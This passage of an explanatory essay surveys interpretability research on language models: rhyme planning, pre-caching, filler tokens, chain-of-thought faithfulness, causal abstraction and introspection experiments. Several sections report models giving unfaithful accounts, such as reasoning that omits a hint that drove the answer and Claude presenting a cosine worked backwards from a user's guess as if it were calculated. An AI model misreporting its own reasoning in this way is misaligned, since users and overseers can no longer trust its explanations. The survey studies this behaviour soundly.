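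The stored candidate also influenced the words in between. In "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", the rabbit features helped produce "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the model chose a transition that suited "habit". They then inserted "rabbit" and "green" as planned words in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, a line about a peaceful night became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some plans.

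In a later experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night". It continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was in the J-lens readouts from the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The model had replaced "coming" with "morning" before it reached the rhyme, so the planned rhyme affected an earlier word. But the researchers made the swap at every position, so the experiment doesn't show where the model kept the plan. The experiment with the line break is better evidence that a plan is carried through the cache.

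Other models seem to plan less. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if one representation helps cause both the planned word and earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this strict standard in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a", and removing the feature changes the output. In rhyming couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

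Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, examined three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. A simple classifier could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But when they replaced activations to test whether the output depended on that information, it did so only in Gemma-3-27B. *What's the plan?* reports that researchers can change the rhyme in many models by steering, which means pushing the activations in a chosen direction. The two results are compatible because steering adds a signal that may be much stronger than the natural one. It can therefore show that a model is able to write towards a given word without showing that it normally does.

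### Preparation or by-product?

It may seem odd that a model trained to predict the next token would prepare for later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explained how training could produce this. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors at all positions. The error at position $j$ depends partly on what the model stored at an earlier position $i$. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the error at position $j$, the total adjustment follows the sum

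$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the model's current prediction. The terms with $j > i$ reward it for storing whatever will help later, even if that is useless now. Wu and colleagues called this pre-caching. Their alternative was the breadcrumbs hypothesis, that the model calculates only what it needs for the next token and the same results happen to be useful at later positions.

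To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models without the terms for $j > i$. These models could still read earlier positions, but training never rewarded them for preparing anything for later ones.

They began with an artificial task that made preparation valuable. Each position contained a random number $x_n$. Most of the time the right output was that same number, but occasionally it was

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

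which depends on the ten numbers before it. A two-layer transformer with ordinary training learned to calculate each sine as soon as it saw the number, although this did nothing for its current output. It did so even when only 1% of positions asked for the sum, which means that about 90% of the sines were never needed. In that case its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answered zero. Transformers can therefore learn to prepare, and in this task they have to.

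The results were different for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, and measured their average error when predicting the next token. The last column below shows that error as the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain.

| Version of GPT-2 | Error (cross-entropy) | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
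| Ordinary training | 3.28 | 27 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 | 30 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 | 206 |

The myopic model gained about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, even though it had never learned to prepare for later ones. This supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis for small models. Preparation became more important as model size increased to Pythia 2.8B, which is about 20 times as large but still tiny by current standards.

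Later work has found both patterns. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined which features of Gemma 2 help a simple readout predict tokens up to five places ahead. Features learned for the benefit of later positions contributed less to these predictions than features used for the next token, which again fits breadcrumbs. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before producing a token contains about later tokens. On sequences generated by a formal grammar, the information declined steadily with distance. On path-finding problems, where an early wrong turn can ruin the route, it remained comparatively high for tokens further ahead.

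Models appear to prepare for later tokens when the task rewards it, but much ordinary text doesn't reward it. An average over ordinary text would also barely reflect an ability that matters mainly at the ends of rhyming lines. The difference between the two hypotheses matters less for the criterion of continuity than it might seem. If layer 21 at "Austin" retrieves the information that Dallas is in Texas, it builds on an earlier result, whether training rewarded the model for storing that information or it was there by luck.

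### What do written tokens add?

Writing a token returns a result to the first layer, which stored activations can't do, and it also commits the model to one choice. Before the model writes the last word of a line, "rabbit" and "habit" can both be active to different degrees. Once the software picks one, every later pass has that word in its input.

Filler tokens can improve a model's answers even though they mean nothing. In experiments by Brauer and colleagues, strings of dots roughly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on short series of equations. The dots contain no information about the equations, so the gain must come from what the model calculates at the dots and later reads through attention. This is also hard to explain with breadcrumbs, because solving an equation doesn't help the model predict that the next token is another dot. The work helps only later, which is what Wu and colleagues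 mean by pre-caching. In their own experiments with multiplication, they found signs that models rely on pre-caching when they use filler tokens, and they suggest that myopic models may be unable to benefit from filler at all.

Some of the benefit of a chain of thought could therefore come from the additional positions it gives the model to compute in, as with the dots, rather than from its content. Researchers have to change the content to find out whether it matters.

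### Do the written steps produce the answer?

In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan and colleagues measured how much each sentence of a model's written reasoning affected what came after it. They had a model solve a problem in writing, stopped it at a particular sentence, and let it continue many times from that sentence and from alternatives with a different meaning. They counted the sentence as important if the final answers differed. They also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. A few sentences had much more influence than the rest. In these, the model typically made a plan or went back on an earlier step, rather than carrying out a calculation.

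Whether the text matters at all depends on how hard the problem is. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, inserted a flawed step halfway through the written reasoning of Qwen 3-4B, a small model with 36 layers, as it judged whether requests for music playlists were harmful or hateful. They called cases "hard" if such errors substantially worsened the model's judgements, and "easy" if the model reached its verdict regardless. They also tracked the model's internal state. By subtracting the average activations for safe requests from those for unsafe ones, they obtained a direction $v$ for how unsafe a request seemed to the model. For each step $s$ of the reasoning, they averaged the activations over its tokens to get $h_s$ and calculated

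$$\alpha_s = \cos(h_s, v)$$

which is higher the more closely the two point the same way. In easy cases the inserted error caused a small change in this value that soon faded. In hard cases the change was larger and lasted for several steps. The researchers had chosen the hard cases because the error affected the outcome, so some internal change was to be expected. What the measurements add is that the error continued to influence the model's state through the steps in between, and did not just tip the balance at the end.

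Written reasoning can also leave out what drove the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models on questions that came with a hint about the answer. Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such models often don't mention factors that clearly influenced them. When the reasoning omits the hint, a reader would think the model had answered from the question alone.

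A text can help produce an answer and still misrepresent where the answer came from. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which a user asked Claude for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and mentioned having got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the 4, although the correct answer is 3. The written 0.8 did lead to the final answer, but the text presented it as a calculated cosine when, according to the attribution graph, the model had obtained it by working backwards from the user's 4.

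The written chain is therefore part of the process when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without it. Its sentences then store results that later passes need, like the carried 1 in addition on paper. On easy problems it is closer to a report, and the model would have given the same answer without it. It isn't a complete record in either case, because each written word summarises a forward pass with dozens of layers, and the next pass also uses many of the unwritten results.

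### Forward pass, conversation or running instance?

If reasoning can extend over many tokens, we have to decide where one process ends and another begins. Philosophers have discussed this mainly in connection with consciousness and the question of who or what a user is talking to.

Jonathan Birch's *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025) describes the flicker hypothesis, which holds that if language models had any experience, it might occur in momentary flickers, each belonging to a separate burst of processing, with no lasting subject behind the conversation. Birch points out that different data centres may handle successive parts of the same conversation, and he regards the impression of a persisting conversation partner as an illusion. Butlin and colleagues consider it possible that each forward pass would be conscious separately, but also that experience would be integrated across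 tokens in a single stream for each instance.

Chalmers compares several candidates for what a user is talking to in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). The weights are a poor candidate because the same weights are used in many conversations at once and may appear to have different beliefs in each. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since a machine can serve many conversations and a conversation can move between machines. He prefers units tied to a particular conversation, such as a virtual instance of the model or a thread that connects the instances involved.

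How the cache works can't show whether the flicker hypothesis is right about experience, but as an account of *reasoning* the hypothesis would leave out too much. The forward pass that produces "rabbit" reads candidates that an earlier pass stored at the line break, so the two passes can't be separate pieces of reasoning. Moving the conversation to another data centre doesn't break this connection, because the new machine can receive a copy of the cache or rebuild it from the text, and later passes read the same results either way. When users share a machine, the attention heads processing one user's conversation don't read another's cache. These facts favour Chalmers's units over the hardware.

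They also show that such a unit has less definite boundaries than a person. If a user asks for a second version of an answer, two continuations can start from the same cache, and neither continues the earlier process more than the other does. The cache also doesn't distinguish the model's own words from anyone else's. When Li and colleagues inserted a flawed step, Qwen calculated keys and values for it as it would have for its own step, and in the hard cases it continued from there, taking up a line of thought it had not begun.

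Anything a model keeps from one conversation to the next is in its weights. Anthropic's researchers found that a model's J-space contained no settled point of view before the training that turns it into an assistant. Afterwards, it contained the assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, even while the model was reading the user's message. Butlin and colleagues describe this as movement towards a coherent, persisting point of view. Such a point of view could make many conversations similar, as a person's character makes their decisions similar, but it doesn't connect them into one process, because a result from one conversation is available in the next only if someone supplies it as text.

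Under our working definition, a process extends as far as later states depend on the content of earlier ones. When the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the process can be a single forward pass over the prompt. When it writes the couplet, the process spans at least a line of verse, and in a long proof it may span thousands of tokens and their cached results. A conversation that turns from the proof to a recipe may well contain two processes, even though the same cache holds both.

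## What evidence would show a real thought process and not a convenient description?

People can describe almost anything that behaves sensibly as reasoning. A description such as "The model first arrived at Texas and then at Austin" is informative only if an experiment could have shown it false. Some philosophers have argued that such descriptions can never be false, because any object carries out any computation if we interpret its states in the right way.

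### Can a rock work out a capital?

Hilary Putnam argued along these lines in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose we want to show that a rock works out the capital of the state containing Dallas. The rock's atoms never return to exactly the same arrangement, so we can label their arrangement at noon "Dallas", the one a second later "Texas" and the one a second after that "Austin". The rock then goes through the two-step procedure in the right order, and the laws of physics ensure that each arrangement brings about the next. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him has so many molecules that some pattern in their movements would match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time.

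Chalmers replied that a procedure also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. A system that finds capitals has to reach Sacramento if it starts from Oakland, but our labels cover only one sequence of the rock's states. An object with enough distinguishable states can still meet this requirement for simple programs, so Chalmers also required the states to have parts. One part might stand for the U.S. state and another for the question, such as "capital" or "governor". Changing either part alone would have to give the right result, whatever the other part was. Nobody has a way of labelling a rock that passes this test.

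### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop Chalmers's reply with tools from the theory of causation. They describe both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for how each depends on others. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if there is a translation $\tau$ from the network's states to the algorithm's states such that, for every permitted intervention $i$,

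$$\tau(\text{Run}(N_i)) = \text{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $N_i$ is the network after the intervention, and $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding change. In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the changed algorithm.

The usual intervention, called an interchange intervention, sets part of the network to the value it would have had with a different input. *Parasite Features* (2026) calls the original input the base and the input that supplies the new value the source. When Anthropic's researchers put California features from a prompt about Oakland into the prompt about Dallas, the Dallas prompt was the base and the Oakland prompt was the source.

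Here is an invented example. A network adds three small numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and we suspect that it uses the algorithm

$$S = a + b, \qquad Y = S + c$$

and that certain activations in a middle layer hold $S$. With the base 3 + 4 + 2, $S$ is 7 and the answer is 9. With the source 5 + 1 + 8, $S$ is 6 and the answer is 14. If we copy the activations for $S$ from the source into the base, the algorithm predicts 6 + 2 = 8, which is the right answer to neither sum. A rival algorithm adds $b$ and $c$ first. If the activations held that result instead, we would expect 3 + 9 = 12.

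| Base | Source | Prediction if the activations hold *a* + *b* | Prediction if they hold *b* + *c* | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 + 2 | 5 + 1 + 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 + 6 + 5 | 2 + 2 + 7 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 8 + 1 + 3 | 4 + 3 + 6 | 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 2 + 5 + 9 | 6 + 2 + 1 | 17 | 5 | 16 |
| 7 + 2 + 4 | 1 + 4 + 3 | 9 | 14 | 9 |

Our algorithm predicts four of the five answers. This share, 80%, is its interchange-intervention accuracy, and the rival's is zero. In the fourth row, the network gave the original answer despite the swap, so it may have computed 16 another way.

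If we had paired 3 + 4 with 5 + 2, the algorithm would have predicted no change, and a network that ignored the activations would have passed. The swaps in the table avoid this problem, but they can't show whether the activations hold a finished sum. If they held 5 and 1 separately and the network added them only later, the answer to the first row would still be 8. We could check this with a source that begins with 9 − 3. The answer should again be 8 if the activations hold the result, 6, but 9 + 3 + 2 = 14 if they hold only the two numbers and later layers add them.

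### When the mapping does the work

In a real network, an intermediate value such as $S$ probably won't occupy a few neurons of its own. Researchers therefore train a map that converts the activations into new coordinates, adjusting it until swapping values in one part of those coordinates has the effects that the algorithm predicts. This brings back the problem of Putnam's rock, because a sufficiently complicated map can create the agreement between network and algorithm that it is meant to find.

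Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The two main assumptions are that each possible input produces different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some possible activations that lead to each output. A map with no limit on its complexity can then identify the inputs from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after an intermediate value is swapped, and select activations that make the network give that output. The algorithm can therefore fit even if the network doesn't contain that intermediate value.

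They also trained such maps. In one task, a sentence introduces two people and says that one gave something to the other, and the model has to complete it with the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With a complicated map, this algorithm reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task.

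Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, gave accuracy that roughly followed the model's own ability as it learned the task. Complicated maps also failed on names that weren't in their training data. These results suggest that an informative test needs a simple map that works on cases not used to fit it and fails on a network with random weights. But Sutter and colleagues point out that they have no formal argument for preferring linear maps. Some networks seem to store information in non-linear ways, and even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so the map may have learned part of the task.

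Even a simple redescription can introduce a step. In an example adapted from Geiger and colleagues, a system looks at two pairs of lamps and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One variable records whether the first pair matches, another already holds the final answer, and the output copies the second variable. Nothing in the system separately records whether the second pair matches, but we can calculate this from the two variables. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. If we count the calculated value as a variable, we can describe the same system as comparing each pair and then comparing the results. This translation is exact only if we accept some odd interventions. To keep "the second pair matches" fixed while the first pair changes, we would have to adjust the stored answer each time.

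The swaps in the J-space are less open to this objection than most. Researchers derived the J-lens directions from a thousand ordinary passages and tested them on separate two-hop questions, and each swap exchanged only two values. They therefore had much less freedom to produce the predicted answers than someone who trains a map on the test questions.

### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 parts of this network that each computed it perfectly on its own. On average, they could read each part as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates, which gives more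 than 45,000 explanations. They also searched the network for places that matched either of two candidate algorithms, and found 159 matches with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that began from a part of the network rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could each tell the two digits apart.

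Given these numbers, researchers should be wary of claiming to have found *the* circuit behind a behaviour. But "exclusive or" is unusually easy to explain in many ways, because an explanation has to fit only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A language model has to use the same weights for a vast range of texts, which should rule out many more explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why.

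The rival explanations of these small networks differ over which logic gates the network uses and where, but they all describe steps, because a network of this type can't compute "exclusive or" without intermediate results. For the Dallas question, the disagreement is over whether there was a step at all, and a swap can distinguish the two accounts. If two descriptions both included Texas as an intermediate step and made the same predictions everywhere, we could conclude that the model reasoned without choosing between them. Similarly, physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but predict the same motion.

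Complete access to a system doesn't guarantee an explanation either. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers already understood its design. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running three video games, including *Donkey Kong*, and removed one transistor at a time. Removing some transistors stopped only one of the games. These transistors belonged to general-purpose parts, such as those that add numbers, but an experimenter might have concluded from the results that some were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

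The chip experiment shows how an ablation can mislead. Removing a part can show that a game needs it, but not what the part does for the game. Predicting how a different number in one of the chip's memory cells would change the screen, and then swapping that number in, would have been a much better test of what the cell stood for.

### From weak to strong evidence

Fluent output is the weakest evidence that a model reasoned, because it fits every account of how the model produced the text. Sonnet 4.5 kept writing good Spanish after researchers replaced Spanish with French in its J-space.

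A model's own explanation is somewhat better evidence, but only if we have reason to think it depends on the process it describes. Claude added 36 and 59 correctly but gave a wrong explanation of how it had done so.

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to detect a property in a model's activations. Dehaene and Naccache mention a language model trained to produce chess games in written notation, whose activations contained a detailed representation of the board and an estimate of the opponent's strength. This makes it much less plausible that the model was only imitating sequences of moves. But a probe can't show that the model uses what the probe detects, and a powerful probe may learn to compute the property on its own. Researchers never agreed on how complicated a probe should be, and Sutter and colleagues think the same debate is returning over the maps used to match a model's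 activations to an algorithm.

Other methods, such as J-lens readouts and natural language autoencoders, describe activations in words. The autoencoders produce a passage of ordinary text. A description can bring up something nobody thought to look for, which a probe for a single property can't do. But a system that writes fluently can also add plausible details that aren't in the activations. Nanda expects J-lens readouts to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses and warns that there will be many false positives. If a readout and an autoencoder both indicate that a model has recognised a test, he gives this some weight, but less than if the methods were independent.

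Interventions are stronger evidence because they show that what the model represents affects its answer, but their results can have more than one explanation. Nanda considers the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might have a general direction for things French and another for capital cities, and their sum might point towards "Paris". Replacing France with another country would then change the answer, even though the model never took a step from France to Paris. In Claude, swapping an intermediate concept takes effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. But when Nanda's team repeated the experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some of the prompts he examined, so the two-step description remains unproven for those prompts.

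He is more impressed by a prompt about a game of repeated choices. The model has to infer from someone's happy or sad reaction whether to repeat the last choice or switch, and then name option A or B. The decision to repeat or switch appeared at a full stop, before the model had to answer, and changing it there changed which option the model named. There is no obvious reason for this information to be present at a full stop unless a later step uses it.

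Interventions can also push a network into states it never enters on its own. Makelov and colleagues, discussed by Méloux and colleagues, warned that an intervention may activate a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs. The answer then changes as predicted, even though the model doesn't normally use that pathway to produce it.

The best evidence is therefore that a description correctly predicts new cases, including what the model does when nobody intervenes. Suppose a model wrongly places a certain town in Oklahoma. If it works in two steps, first identifying the state and then recalling a fact about it, it should name Oklahoma City when asked for the capital of the town's state and Oklahoma's governor when asked who governs that state. Separate associations might produce one of these mistakes, but there would be no reason to expect all the mistakes to agree. A map fails this kind of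 test if it fits its training examples perfectly but doesn't work for new names. Geiger and colleagues likewise think that questions about implementation are best studied through generalisation and prediction.

### How much do models know about their own processing?

Researchers can test a model's self-reports by altering its activations and checking whether it reports the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the representation of a concept to models' activations and asked whether they detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models he tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most suitable layer and strength. In some of these cases, it reported the injection before it had written anything related to the concept, so it can't have inferred the answer from its own text.

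He also inserted an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into the text as if the model had written it. When he asked about the word, the model usually said it was an accident. If he had also added the representation of "bread" to the activations at an earlier point, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it. This suggests that the model checks the word against its earlier internal states to judge whether it meant to write it. It also shows that a report can depend on internal states and still contain an invented explanation.

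In the J-space experiments of 2026, Sonnet 4.5 correctly reported an implanted concept in 54% of trials. The methods differed from those used in 2025, so this result doesn't directly measure progress since then. The reports failed when researchers implanted only the part of a concept that lay outside the J-space. A model may thus be able to report reliably on some of its processing but not on the rest. This would help explain why Claude described its method of addition so poorly, although Dehaene and Naccache caution that the evidence for this division is still insufficient.

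Some internal states seem to track the model's own performance without appearing in its reports. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, "damn" appeared in the readouts when a model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. When researchers wrote the beginning of a reply that went against the model's preferences, "BUT" appeared, though the model continued the reply without objecting.

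All these experiments concern single concepts, which are much less to report than a line of reasoning. In a better test, a model would solve a problem silently and then list its intermediate results. Researchers could replace one of those results with a different one during the calculation and see whether the list changed along with the answer. If the answer changed but the list still contained the original result, the list would be a reconstruction.

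### Tests that could decide the matter

A model may take real steps on particular questions without combining the results into a single process. Each test below bears on whether the steps are real, whether their results combine, or both.

| Test | Would favour a unified process | Would count against it | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do current contents govern what enters next? | Contents of every kind affect what enters | Each kind affects only its own kind | No |
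| Interference between two tasks | Unrelated tasks disrupt each other if both need the shared contents | Only tasks that use the same specialised circuits disrupt each other | In part |
| Share of behaviour that the steps predict | Steps predict most answers and errors on unselected problems | Shortcuts predict more of them | Only on selected problems |
| Unfamiliar combinations | Steps work on facts that never occurred together | Success depends on similar examples in training | Yes, with mixed results |
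| Delayed association | Removing shared contents impairs links across a gap, but not between neighbours | Removal makes no difference, or impairs both equally | Preliminary result in favour |
| Rule for a whole sequence | Removal impairs only predictions that need the overall rule | Removal impairs all predictions equally | No reported result |
| Deliberate avoidance | A content helps the model avoid saying a word | The content only makes the word more likely | Yes, with a result in favour |

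Testing whether the J-space's current contents affect what enters it next would directly address Butlin and colleagues' doubts about a single stream. Researchers would have to change the J-space directly, because if they changed the prompt instead, attention could read the new words and the existing contents might make no difference. For example, they could insert either "river" or "money" while a model reads the word "bank", and see which meaning appears in later layers. An effect here would be unsurprising, because the inserted words are related to "bank". It would be stronger evidence if a calculation in progress affected what the model picked up from an unrelated poem.

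Thinking about citrus fruits made Sonnet 4.5's arithmetic results less prominent in the J-space, though this is only one pair of tasks. The two tasks may share a limited store, or they may interfere because both need the same layers. Adding a task that doesn't depend on the J-space, such as keeping lines of text to a fixed width, could separate these explanations. If thinking about fruit disrupted arithmetic but not line breaks, and a second task that uses the J-space disrupted both fruit and arithmetic, a shared store would be the natural explanation. Finding no interference would be weaker evidence against a shared store, because a store with plenty of room could hold both tasks.

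The closest figures for how much behaviour the steps predict come from swapping intermediates in two-hop questions, which produced the predicted answer in 54–70% of trials. Researchers wrote those questions to require two steps, so we can't infer from the figures how often a model reasons in steps in general. A fairer test would draw questions at random from those people actually ask. The researchers would write down the proposed steps in advance, predict the answers with and without swaps, and compare their accuracy with that of an account based on shortcuts. They couldn't add a new exception for every failure, because a description with enough exceptions is no better than a list of the answers.

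In tests of unfamiliar combinations, models can often combine a made-up fact with a real one, but they struggle to combine two made-up facts that they learned separately. Researchers could extend this test by replacing the concept from an earlier step with one that has never occurred with the question, then checking whether the later step still handles it correctly. If it does, the success would be hard to attribute to a stored association between the question and the answer.

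The delayed-association test with "violin" and "river" came out of the exchange between Dehaene and Naccache and Anthropic's researchers. In preliminary results, removing J-space contents impaired the link between the words only across longer gaps, which leaves open whether the removal disrupted storage or lookup. Researchers could find out by removing contents only at the words in the gap, not at either end. If predictions got worse, the model would have to be carrying something through the gap. If they didn't, it would be retrieving the earlier word when needed. Such retrieval can still be part of a continuous line of reasoning, though it is less like human working memory.

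Dehaene and Naccache also suggest a test that neuroscientists use with patients who can't communicate. In a sequence such as AAAAB, the last item breaks the local pattern, but if the whole sequence repeats many times, B becomes the expected item. Sleeping people and coma patients still respond to the local pattern, but picking up the overall rule seems to require consciousness. In a language model, the test would be to remove J-space contents and see whether this impairs predictions based on the overall rule but not those based on the local pattern.

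One of the clearest results comes from an avoidance test. Researchers gave Claude a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which implies France without naming it, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. They then removed the J-lens direction for "France", which had been identified because it makes the model more likely to say that word. In later layers (18 to 22), the removal made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, as one would expect if the direction were simply a tendency to say the word. In earlier layers (9 to 13), it hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but the model failed about five times as often when told to avoid it. The direction had been helping the model avoid saying "France", so at that stage the model was using the content according to its instructions.
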